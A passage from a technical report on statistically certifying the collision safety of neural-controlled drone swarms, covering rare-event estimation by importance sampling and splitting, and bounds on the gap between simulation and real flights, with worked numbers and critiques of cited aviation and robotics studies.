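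If the opponent has a short list of possible attacks, the analyst can test each one separately. If β is divided among 100 jamming patterns, each pattern needs 1,833 failure-free missions, or about 127 days of simulated flight for all 100. The 1 percent bound then holds for whichever pattern the opponent picks before the mission, as long as the other conditions are still drawn at random. Drawing the patterns at random would bound only the average failure probability across them, as with a mixture of swarm sizes.

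A list does not cover an opponent who watches the swarm and changes tactics during the flight. The analyst can simulate such an opponent as another controller, but the bound then applies only to that controller. Directive 3000.09 requires confidence that weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It also requires a new senior review if the expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. The old missions would not support that review because the swarm flew them against different tactics.

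## Estimating rare collisions by importance sampling and splitting

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can estimate the probability of a very rare collision without simulating millions of uneventful missions. Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then reweights the results to correct for this. Multilevel splitting takes simulated missions that have come close to a collision and runs several copies onward from that point. Both methods estimate the probability itself, whereas the earlier methods give an upper bound on it with a stated confidence.

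The plain estimate is the number of collisions divided by the number of missions, N. If the true probability is p, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by p) is

√( (1−p) / (N·p) )

For p = 10⁻⁵, a 10 percent error requires 10 million missions, or 19 years of simulated flight. About 100 of those missions end in a collision. A sample of only 10,000 missions has a 90 percent chance of containing no collisions, which would give no useful estimate. Aviation engineers face the same problem. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) note that a near-miss probability of 10⁻⁹ takes billions of simulated encounters to estimate reliably.

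### Importance sampling

Suppose the swarm of 20 drones meets a strong gust in one mission out of 1,000. One percent of these gusty missions end in a collision, and calm missions never do, so the collision probability is 10⁻⁵. The analyst changes the simulator so that half of all missions meet a gust. Gusts are now 500 times as common as they should be, so each collision counts as only 1/500. In general, the estimate is

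p ≈ (1/N) · Σ wᵢcᵢ, summed over all missions

where cᵢ is 1 if mission i ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the probability of the mission's random inputs under the original distribution divided by their probability under the new one. In this example, 20,000 missions give a 10 percent error, compared with 10 million plain missions.

The method saves this much only if the analyst knows which conditions lead to collisions. Suppose 2 in 100,000 calm missions also collide because the network mishandles a rare formation. The true probability is then about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Of the 20,000 simulated missions, 10,000 are calm, and there is an 82 percent chance that none of these collides. The analyst would then report 10⁻⁵, a third of the true value, with an apparent error of only 10 percent. If one calm mission does collide, its weight is 2 instead of 0.002, and it raises the estimate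 to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ by itself. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but any single result is likely to be far off, usually too low.

Weights also become less reliable as the number of random inputs grows, according to *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024). If wind pushes each of the 20 drones in three directions at each of 600 steps, a mission has 36,000 random inputs. Shifting the average of each input by 0.02 standard deviations raises the mean squared weight from 1 to about 1.8 million. A handful of missions then carry nearly all the total weight. The gust example avoids this because the analyst changes only one input.

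The cross-entropy method uses simulations to choose the new distribution. The analyst simulates a batch of missions and keeps the 10% with the smallest separations between drones. The analyst then fits a distribution to the random inputs of those missions, weighting each mission to account for the original probabilities, and draws the next batch from it. After several rounds, collisions are common. The analyst then freezes the distribution and estimates p from a fresh batch.

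This procedure can converge on one type of failure and miss the others. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak (2018), in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents*, warn that such searches usually converge to very small regions, which can make the estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude. A common safeguard is to keep drawing some missions from the original distribution. If 10 percent of missions are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10, which limits the error from an overlooked failure but does little to help find it.

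### Multilevel splitting

In multilevel splitting, the analyst breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For the swarm, the levels could be reached when any two drones come within 4, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0.5 metres of each other. A mission has to pass through each level to reach the next, so

p = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(level 5 | level 4)

The analyst starts 1,000 missions and saves the simulator's complete state whenever one reaches the first level. If 100 missions reach it, the first factor is 0.1. The analyst then restarts 1,000 copies from the saved states, with fresh random gusts, and counts how many reach the second level. The process continues until some copies collide.

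Suppose each of the five factors is 0.1, so p = 10⁻⁵. If all the runs were independent and every saved state had the same chance of leading to the next level, the relative error would be about

√( 5 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000) ) ≈ 21 percent

Plain simulation would need about 2.2 million missions to reach the same error, while splitting uses 5,000 runs, most of which start partway through a mission. The real error of splitting is larger because copies of the same mission resemble one another. After several levels, all the surviving copies may descend from a few original missions. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak identify this as a cause of high variance and sometimes of finding no accident at all.

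The version that restarts missions in mid-flight is called an interacting particle system, in which each "particle" is a simulated mission. Zaker and colleagues divide the copies as evenly as possible. If 130 out of 1,000 missions reach a level, each is copied seven times, and 90 chosen at random are copied once more.

Subset simulation instead changes a mission's random inputs, including its starting state, and simulates the mission again. *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (Mishra, Maskell and colleagues, 2016) begins with 100 runs and keeps the 10 with the smallest separations. The smallest separation among the other 90 becomes the next threshold, so each level has a probability of about 0.1. Each of the 10 then starts a chain of 10 new runs, made by slightly changing the previous run's inputs at random. The method rejects any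 change that takes the separation back above the threshold and counts the previous run again. It must also reject some changes that make the inputs less likely, to preserve the original probabilities.

### Results for aircraft and cars

In aviation, importance sampling can start from existing probabilistic models of how aircraft behave near one another. Katz and colleagues describe models built from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. Engineers can bias such a model towards encounters that are likely to end in a near miss, then reweight the results. In earlier modelling and simulation, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large airliners, cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft had it and about 62 when both did.

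Splitting has been used for larger groups. Blom and Bakker (2011), in *Final Report on Monte Carlo speed-up studies*, applied it to a proposed system in which airliners keep themselves apart without air traffic controllers. They simulated encounters of two aircraft and of eight aircraft, as well as dense random traffic. They used 13 levels for the two- and eight-aircraft encounters, from a horizontal distance of 6 nautical miles (11 km) down to 100 metres. Simulations of an earlier design had used eight levels, the first few of which were conflicts predicted minutes in advance. Those first few levels did not work for the new design because its aircraft share their planned routes, so there were hardly any predicted conflicts.

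Mishra and colleagues simulated a drone and another aircraft flying towards each other on parallel paths 1,000 metres apart. They defined a conflict as the two coming within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other. In one example, subset simulation estimated the conflict probability at 0.52 × 10⁻⁴ from 500 runs. After the aircraft had passed each other, some estimates fell to around 10⁻⁷, while plain simulation with the same number of runs found no conflicts.

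These estimates may be much too high, because the published algorithm favours changes that bring the aircraft closer together, which distorts the original probabilities. In the paper's introductory example, a random point has about a 0.00025 chance of landing in a small circle. Plain sampling with 100,000 points gave 0.00015, but subset simulation gave about 0.02. The same problem may affect the paper's comparison of accuracy. With 10,000 samples, the relative error was 48 percent for plain simulation and 4 percent for subset simulation, which put the conflict probability at about 1 in 100. But a 48 percent error for plain simulation implies a probability of about 4 in 10,000. The subset simulation results varied little between repetitions, but they may all have been about 20 times too high.

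Zaker and colleagues studied two self-driving cars that move into the same empty lane at once. When their "awareness zones" overlap, one car gets the other's position and intentions and can turn back. The levels are six nested ellipses around each car, and a collision occurs when the innermost ellipses touch. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions, each with 100 particles.

| Size of awareness zone (innermost ellipse = 1) | Collision probability, splitting | Collision probability, plain simulation |
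|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.63 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.67 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.70 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.74 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

A zone 10 percent larger reduces the estimated risk by a factor of about 350. The two methods agree closely in the first two rows, which is good evidence that the splitting works there. The third row is less certain because its plain runs produced no collisions. The plain results in the first two rows appear to come from at least a million runs. If the third row also used a million, about eight collisions should have occurred, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 2,000. Either that row used fewer runs or the splitting estimate is too high.

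### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail, but does not estimate how often it fails. A reinforcement learning algorithm controls the simulator's disturbances and searches for the most probable sequence of them that causes a collision. A run that ends in a collision scores the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, and a run without one receives a large or infinite penalty. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the algorithm can control a complicated simulator just by choosing the seeds of its random number generators.

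*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests of prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, in simulated encounters between two and three aircraft. The tests searched for the most likely near misses, including cases that TCAS handled better, and the results went to the development team. For a swarm, the same search could find a specific sequence of gusts and sensor errors that makes two drones collide, so that engineers can replay the collision and fix its cause.

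Such a search provides no guarantees, because it may miss collisions that are possible. It also doesn't compute the total probability of all the sequences that end in a collision, which is far larger than the probability of any single sequence it finds. Its results are still useful for estimation, because the analyst can direct importance sampling towards each type of failure found.

### Why swarms are harder

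Little or no published work appears to apply importance sampling or splitting to neural-controlled swarms. The car study uses a conventional steering controller, and the aircraft studies simulate pilots, rule-based systems or simple motion models.

The closest work on neural policies concerns single agents. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often an agent's own random actions lead to a rare event. They alter the parameters of the agent's neural network to make the event more common, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. They tested this on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, with more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. The method requires a policy that chooses its actions at random, but many drone controllers always give the same command for the same input.

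Splitting also works poorly with a deterministic controller if a mission's only randomness is in its starting state, because every copy restarted in mid-flight repeats the original exactly. Mishra and colleagues point out that an interacting particle system then has no advantage over plain simulation, so they use subset simulation to vary the starting state. Random gusts and sensor noise would make the copies differ, but a good controller suppresses much of their effect. Subset simulation has difficulty when the swarm is very sensitive to its starting state. A small change can then produce a completely different mission, so the chain rejects most changes and keeps repeating the same run.

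A swarm can also fail in many ways. Any of the 190 pairs of drones can collide, and if each of the 20 drones can lose its radio, a sensor or a motor, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations of working and failed parts. Blom and Bakker's air traffic model had about 10¹¹⁰ combinations of discrete conditions. A standard splitting run can easily miss a rare combination. For example, they assumed that an aircraft's position transmitter is down with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a given aircraft's transmitter is down in an average of only 0.5 out of 10,000 simulated missions.

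Blom, Bakker and Krystul (2007) address this by combining the conditions into a few groups and using importance sampling for the rare switches between them. Blom and Bakker applied this method to two-aircraft encounters, with about 10,000 particles per group of conditions, but said that an effective approach for larger groups of aircraft still had to be developed. They also could not find a practical way to use importance sampling for the initial traffic, although an earlier study had suggested it might speed up the simulations by a factor of up to 15.6.

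Splitting also needs a measure of how close a mission is to failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the method's efficiency depends strongly on the choice of levels. The obvious measure for a swarm, the distance between the two closest drones, can be misleading. Two drones flying side by side 0.6 metres apart may be safe. A drone that loses its radio after 20 seconds may be 10 metres from its neighbours and still set off a chain of evasive moves that ends in a collision half a minute later. Splitting with levels based on distance would discard this mission before the evasive moves began.

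Automatic methods for choosing the measure do not fully solve this. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) finds earlier automatic methods ineffective when an event is rare because of its timing, and proposes a measure that also uses the state of the model's timers. This requires a formal model with explicit timers, which a black-box flight simulator does not provide. Retraining the network could also make old levels useless, as the new route-sharing system did for Blom and Bakker.

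### Why the estimates lack a guarantee

The binomial bound holds for any sample size because each plain mission counts as 0 or 1. In importance sampling, a mission with a collision counts as its weight instead of 1. The largest weight in the gust example is about 2, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but with 20,000 missions and β = 10⁻⁶ it adds a margin of 3.7 percentage points to an estimate of 10⁻⁵. The same number of plain missions without a collision would give an upper bound of 0.07 percent. The usual error bars are much narrower, but they depend on the spread of the observed weights, so they can miss a rare failure with a large weight.

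In splitting, the copies share ancestors and are not independent, so the binomial formula does not apply. Blom and Bakker cite a proof that the estimates converge to the true probability under certain technical conditions. But convergence alone does not show how large the error is with 1,000 particles.

Importance sampling gives estimates that are correct on average, as does splitting with levels fixed in advance. This guarantees only a lower bound on the collision probability, which is less useful than an upper bound. By Markov's inequality, the estimate exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5 percent of the time, so an estimate of 10⁻⁵ implies with 95 percent confidence that the true probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁷. A low estimate does not establish that the true probability is low, because the simulations may have missed an entire type of failure.

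The analyst can recover an upper bound by testing gusty and calm missions separately. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the binomial bounds for the two, the overall failure probability satisfies

V ≤ 0.001·ε₁ + 0.999·ε₂

With β divided equally between the tests, 1,444 gusty missions without a collision reduce the first term to 10⁻⁵. Reducing the second term to the same level takes about 1.45 million calm missions, so testing gusts separately saves almost no missions. If a proof tool could rule out collisions in calm missions, 1,375 gusty missions without a collision would be enough to certify a collision probability of 10⁻⁵, provided that strong gusts occur in no more than one mission out of 1,000.

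## How the guarantee depends on the simulator

Simulated missions are drawn from the simulator's distribution, so ε limits the chance that the next simulated mission fails, not the next real one. Running more simulations tightens that limit but doesn't show how well the simulator matches real conditions. For example, no simulation can establish that strong gusts occur in at most one real mission out of 1,000. To make a claim about real flights, the analyst also needs to know how far the real distribution can differ from the simulated one.

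### Adding the gap to the bound

The simplest way to express the gap is the total variation distance τ, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between simulation and reality. If V_sim and V_real are the probabilities that a mission fails in each, then

V_real ≤ V_sim + τ

To certify a real failure probability of ε, the analyst must therefore show a failure probability of at most ε − τ in simulation. The table gives the number of failure-free simulated missions required at β = 10⁻⁶.

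| Claim about real missions, ε | Distance τ | Simulated missions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 270 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 454 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 2,757 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | no number is enough |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000005 | 27.6 million |

A better proof cannot remove the added τ. Suppose radio interference makes the swarm fail in 2 percent of real missions but never occurs in the simulator, which matches reality in every other respect. Then τ is 0.02, and at least 2 percent of real missions fail even if the swarm never fails in simulation.

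### Correcting a conformal threshold

Hashemi and colleagues allow for a difference between the simulator and the real system in their conformal method, which widens a surrogate network's predicted tube by a calibrated error. They choose an f-divergence, such as total variation, to measure how far apart two distributions are, and they set a radius τ. The real distribution may be any distribution within τ of the simulator's.

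Next they turn to the nonconformity scores. Each score is a function of the mission's trajectory, so the real and simulated scores cannot differ by more than the trajectories do. A threshold that covers a share c of simulated scores therefore covers at least c − τ of real ones. To cover 1−ε of real missions, it has to cover 1−ε+τ of simulated missions. With a small correction for the m calibration missions, the adjusted failure level is

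ε̄ = 1 − (1 + 1/m)(1 − ε + τ)

For ε = 0.05, τ = 0.02 and m = 1,000, this gives 1 − 1.001 × 0.97, or about 0.029. The equivalent formula in later work by Hashemi and colleagues moves the threshold from the 951st smallest score to the 972nd. The smallest usable calibration batch grows from 19 missions to 66. The increase in the tube's width depends on the gap between those two scores, which can be large if a few missions go badly wrong.

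If ε is no larger than τ, the threshold would have to cover at least 100 percent of simulated missions, so the method gives no certificate. The guarantee is only marginal, but the analyst can get one with a stated confidence by using the binomial formula with ε − τ in place of ε, as in the table above.

In tests on two systems, Hashemi and colleagues used a second simulation with stronger noise in place of the real system. The systems were a quadcopter that hovered for five seconds under a neural controller and an unstable oscillator with two state variables.

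| System | Noise variance, relative to the simulator | Allowed τ | Promised coverage | Measured, no correction | Measured, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1.8 times | 0.15 | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadcopter | 2.2 times | 0.25 | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Oscillator | 1.9 times | 0.225 | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% |

The measured figures are the share of scores below the threshold. Every threshold missed its target before correction and met it afterward. Even without the correction, the quadcopter's full tube contained all 10,000 test trajectories, because the tube also allows for every permitted starting state. The oscillator's uncorrected tube contained only 56.5 percent of its test trajectories.

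### The accuracy that a rare-collision claim requires

To certify a collision probability of one in a million, the analyst needs τ below one in a million. The probability of every event must then differ between the simulator and reality by less than this amount. If gusts of a certain strength occur in 1.0 percent of real missions and 0.9 percent of simulated ones, τ is at least 0.001, which is a thousand times too large.

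Other f-divergences do not solve the problem. The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between real and simulated probabilities. If this divergence is 0.02 and the simulated failure probability is one in a million, the real failure probability can still be about 0.3 percent.

The size of τ also depends heavily on what the analyst compares. If the swarm's 36,000 random wind pushes per mission are independent and typically 1 percent stronger in reality than in simulation, the total variation distance between whole missions is about 0.8, because the small difference becomes detectable over so many pushes. The drones' largest prediction error may barely change, so it makes sense to measure τ on the scores, as Hashemi and colleagues did in their experiments.

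They estimated it from 300,000 trajectories. Flying that many of the swarm's one-minute missions for real would take 208 days of continuous flight. Even then, samples alone cannot put a useful upper limit on the total variation distance between two arbitrary continuous distributions, because the distributions could differ in details too fine for the samples to show.

A threshold requires less information, only how often real missions score above it. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality shows that 18,445 real flights are enough to estimate that frequency to within one percentage point for all thresholds at once, with 95 percent confidence. But if one finished tube is tested directly, 299 real flights without a failure are enough to certify a failure probability of at most 1 percent at the same confidence, so an analyst who can fly that many has little reason to estimate τ.

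The distance τ is more useful as a stated assumption. If the simulated failure probability is at most 0.1 percent, the 1 percent claim holds as long as τ is no more than 0.009. Before any flight, engineers can discuss whether the simulator is likely to be that accurate.

### Measuring distance or reweighting conditions

Total variation can be nearly as large for a small displacement as for a large one. If every real drone flies 1 centimetre lower than in simulation, and altitudes normally vary by only a millimetre or two, the real and simulated altitudes hardly overlap, so τ is close to 1. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, is only 1 centimetre.

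As described for limited tampering, a tube fitted with a safety radius around each sampled trajectory has a failure probability of at most ε + μ/radius, where μ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real trajectory distributions. A team could estimate an upper bound on μ by flying real missions, replaying each one in the simulator from the same start and with the same measured wind, and averaging the distance between the real and simulated trajectories. This works because μ is the smallest average distance over all possible pairings.

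If the distances have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, about 100 flights are enough to estimate the average to within 2 centimetres. With a radius of 1 metre, an average of 5 centimetres adds five percentage points to the failure bound. But 100 flights can miss rare, large errors. If one flight in 1,000 ends 100 metres off course, such flights add 10 centimetres to the true average, but there is a 90 percent chance that none of them is among the 100.

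In the simulated test of *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, μ was at most 0.0243. If the radius was 0.03, as in the paper's first experiment, the added term alone would be 0.81, and it would be unsurprising that the measured failure rates stayed below the bound.

Likelihood-ratio weights are better suited to known differences in operating conditions. Suppose strong wind occurs in 10 percent of simulated missions and 20 percent of real ones. The analyst weights each windy simulated mission by 2 and each calm one by 0.89, then calculates the failure rate or the conformal threshold from the weighted missions. If 5 percent of windy missions and 0.1 percent of calm ones fail, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.59 to 1.08 percent. This method requires no flights because the weights come from weather records. About 1,500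 independent wind readings would determine the 20 percent figure to within two percentage points.

If no weight exceeds K, the real failure probability is at most K times the simulated one. This bound can support claims about very rare collisions because it multiplies the simulated probability instead of adding to it. With K = 2, certifying a real failure probability of at most one in a million takes 27.6 million simulated missions, and τ need not be below one in a million.

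The weights correct only how often each condition occurs. The simulator still has to reproduce what happens in those conditions and include every real cause of failure, because a fault that never occurs in simulation would need an infinite weight.

### Measuring the error at each step

Engineers can also compare the simulator and the hardware one step at a time. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) commanded a real robot and compared its measured position a moment later with a simple model's prediction. They repeated this N times and kept the largest error, Λ. This is scenario optimization with one parameter, so the usual formula bounds the chance that a new error exceeds Λ.

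For small wheeled robots, they used 600 observations, enough to support a claim about 99.5 percent of steps with 95 percent confidence. For a four-legged robot, they used 100 observations, which support a claim about 97 percent of steps. They then added a random error of up to Λ to every simulated step and looked for controllers that were safe in at least 99 percent of simulated runs. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 further tests on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one. By the binomial formula, those tests alone show with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 7.2 percent for the wheeled robots and below 25.9 percent for the four-legged one.

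The guarantee on the error covers a single step. If a run lasts 200 steps and each step has a 0.5 percent chance of a larger error, the union bound on the chance of a larger error during the run is 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing about the whole run. The team could instead record the largest one-step error of any drone in each real flight. The largest value in 299 flights would bound the one-step errors in at least 99 percent of new flights, with 95 percent confidence. Testing a finished tube takes just as many flights, but the team could reuse the measured error for later controllers flown in similar conditions.

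Drawing a fresh random error at each step can also hide a persistent fault. If a drone drifts 1 centimetre in the same direction at every step and nothing corrects it, it is 6 metres off course after 600 steps. Random errors of up to 1 centimetre in either direction mostly cancel out, typically leaving it about 14 centimetres off. A simulation with random errors would therefore understate the effect of a badly calibrated sensor.

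The same team compared whole runs in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022). They gave each run a score that is positive when the robot meets its goal. They then searched for the test condition with the worst average score in simulation, and for the condition with the largest average difference between the real and simulated scores. Subtracting the largest difference from the worst simulated score gives a lower bound on the real average score in every condition tested.

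If a swarm's worst average separation in simulation is 1.2 metres, and the average differs by at most 0.4 metres on hardware, then the hardware average is at least 0.8 metres. Individual missions could still end in a collision. The search saves hardware runs by testing next where the current estimate is high or uncertain, but its guarantee requires a preset limit on how sharply scores change between conditions.

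A single error bound for all situations can be needlessly large, since a model may be accurate in slow flight and inaccurate in sharp turns. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the bound vary with the system's state and command. They compared a simple mathematical model of a wheeled robot with a detailed simulator that includes random noise. A controller designed with an earlier bound that ignored the noise collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point, while one designed with the new bound had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

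Despite the title, the study used no hardware, and it leaves measuring the gap on real data to future work. Its formal guarantee of about 96 percent applies to the average trajectory, not to individual runs. The data requirement would also be a problem for real robots. Covering the robot's three state variables at the stated spacing takes at least 4.9 million states, which makes over 2 trillion trials with 441 commands and 1,000 repeats for each. At the stated 0.01 seconds per trial, they would take nearly 700 years on one robot, and a grid over the swarm's 120 state variables would be infeasible. The reported data collection took 8.7 hours, so the team probably used far fewer trials than the stated settings imply.

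### Combining many simulations with a few flights

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of real trials to correct an average from many simulated ones. The team runs some missions both in reality and in simulation, and many others only in simulation. The estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired missions

Suppose the swarm succeeds in 95 percent of 10,000 simulated missions. In 60 paired missions, it succeeds 55 times in simulation and 50 times in reality. The correction is −5/60, or −8.3 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 86.7 percent.

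In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested this on a robot arm that picks up and places objects. They used 60 paired evaluations and computed 90 percent confidence intervals that are valid for any sample size.

| Learned policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|
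| Policy trained on one object | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | about −0.05 | none |

In the first test, 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Further simulations could narrow it only so far, because the 60 paired trials limit the precision of the correction. In the last test, the simulated results contained almost no information about which real trials would go well.

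The intervals also assume the simulated trials come from the same distribution as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and took most of their extra simulated objects from a separate digital collection. They filtered out objects unlike the real ones, but those that remained could still differ from the real objects in ways that affect the result.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use control variates, a related method that scales the simulated scores to match the real ones as closely as possible. With n real trials, k additional simulations and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate falls to

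1 − ρ² · k/(k+n)

times its value without simulation. With unlimited simulations, a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of real trials needed, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by about four fifths. These savings are larger than those on the robot arm partly because the method estimates the variance from the data. Badithela and colleagues point out that its intervals therefore have no proven coverage for small samples. In their tests, coverage could fall as they added simulations.

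Neither method makes it easier to certify that collisions are very rare. Suppose 100 real flights and a million simulated missions all end safely. The real swarm might still have a fault, missing from the simulator, that causes a collision in 2.9 percent of missions. A swarm with that fault would have a more than 5 percent chance of completing all 100 flights safely. Without further assumptions about the simulator, no valid method can therefore give a 95 percent confidence bound much below 3 percent from these results. Certifying a collision rate of one in a million would still take about 3 million real flights. Luo and colleagues say that measuring such tail risks is critical but not the focus of their work.

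Two newer studies try to get more information from each real trial. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to robot manipulation, using scenes simulated with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from images. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) chooses which real trials to run within a budget of 100, varying the camera viewpoint, table height and object position. A team testing drones could choose starting layouts and wind conditions the same way, but the binomial formula would not apply directly to the results, because the chosen flights would not be random draws from the operating conditions.

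Pairing is likely to be harder for a swarm than for a robot arm, because a small difference in wind can change which of two drones gives way, and the missions then develop differently. For each real trial, Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions to get a steadier prediction. The same approach could help with a swarm, but it would require more simulation.

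### Modelling errors that matter in a swarm

Some simulator errors appear only when drones fly together. Rotor downwash, the stream of air below a drone, pushes down any drone that passes underneath. A simulator that models each drone separately leaves out this effect, and tests of a single drone do not reveal the omission. It matters most when drones are close together, which is when collisions happen. If downwash accelerates a drone downwards at 1 metre per second squared for half a second, the drone drops 12.5 centimetres, a quarter of the 0.5-metre collision distance.

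Sensing delay also matters most at close range. If two drones approach head-on at 2 metres per second each and their position data are a tenth of a second old, each network reacts to a gap that is 40 centimetres, or almost a full collision distance, larger than the real one.

The effect of packet loss, the failure of radio messages to arrive, depends on when messages are lost as well as how many. Suppose each drone broadcasts 50 messages a second and 10 percent are lost. If losses are independent, the chance of losing a given run of five messages is one in 100,000. A burst of interference lasting a tenth of a second can remove all five at once, and it may do so for every drone in the area. A simulator that has the correct average loss rate but treats losses as independent would produce such gaps far too rarely.

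Faults that strike all the drones together can be much more dangerous than independent ones. Suppose two drones that pass close to each other collide only if both have lost their position signal, and 30 pairs pass this closely in each mission. If each drone independently loses its signal in one mission out of 1,000, the collision probability is at most 30 × 0.001², or 0.003 percent. If all 20 drones lose their signals together in one mission out of 1,000, the upper limit is 0.1 percent, about 33 times as high. Each drone has the same failure rate in both cases, so testing drones individually could not distinguish the two cases.

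Faults that affect the whole swarm are also harder to find than independent ones. In 100 missions with 20 drones each, a fault that occurs independently in each drone with a probability of one in 1,000 per mission has an 86 percent chance of appearing at least once. A fault that affects the whole swarm with the same probability per mission has only a 10 percent chance.

Some errors shared by all the drones have little effect on the distance between them. If every drone's position signal is wrong by 1 metre in the same direction, the drones still keep the right distance from one another, though they may hit a building. A shared error is most dangerous when it disables the sensors, radio or network that the drones use to avoid each other. An incorrect simulator setting, such as a delay of 20 milliseconds when the real delay is 60, affects every drone in every simulated mission, so running more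 missions does not average it out.

### A swarm in two simulators and on real robots

The cloakroom study by Abeywickrama and colleagues gives an idea of how large the gap can be for a real swarm. Besides the 1,000 trials in a simplified simulator and 10 in a detailed one, the team ran five with real robots. In each, five wheeled robots searched a 3.7-metre-square arena for objects to carry. They had to stay out of a red zone in front of a fire exit, and only one at a time could enter the amber zone around it. The simplified simulator had perfect object detection, while the detailed one included friction, collisions and more realistic noise, and ran the same code as the real robots.

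The table shows the average time in each situation during a 200-second trial.

| Situation | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |

The relative difference was largest for the last situation, which involves several robots at once. In the model built from the simplified simulator, a robot was in the red zone at 14 of 200 sampled moments, or about 14 seconds. The swarm broke the rule in both simulators, but less often than it actually did.

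These figures come from few trials, and the cameras sometimes lost track of the real robots, once for 22.8 seconds. Abeywickrama and colleagues say it is too expensive to run enough physical trials to find out whether the differences would shrink on average.

If the averages were exact, they would also set a minimum for τ, because the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can differ by at most τ between two distributions. A robot was in the red zone 36.5 percent of the time in reality, 23 percent in the detailed simulator and 7 percent in the simplified one, so τ would be at least 0.135 for the detailed simulator and 0.295 for the simplified one. With the total variation correction for whole missions, even a million trials in the simplified simulator could not certify a failure probability below about 30 percent.
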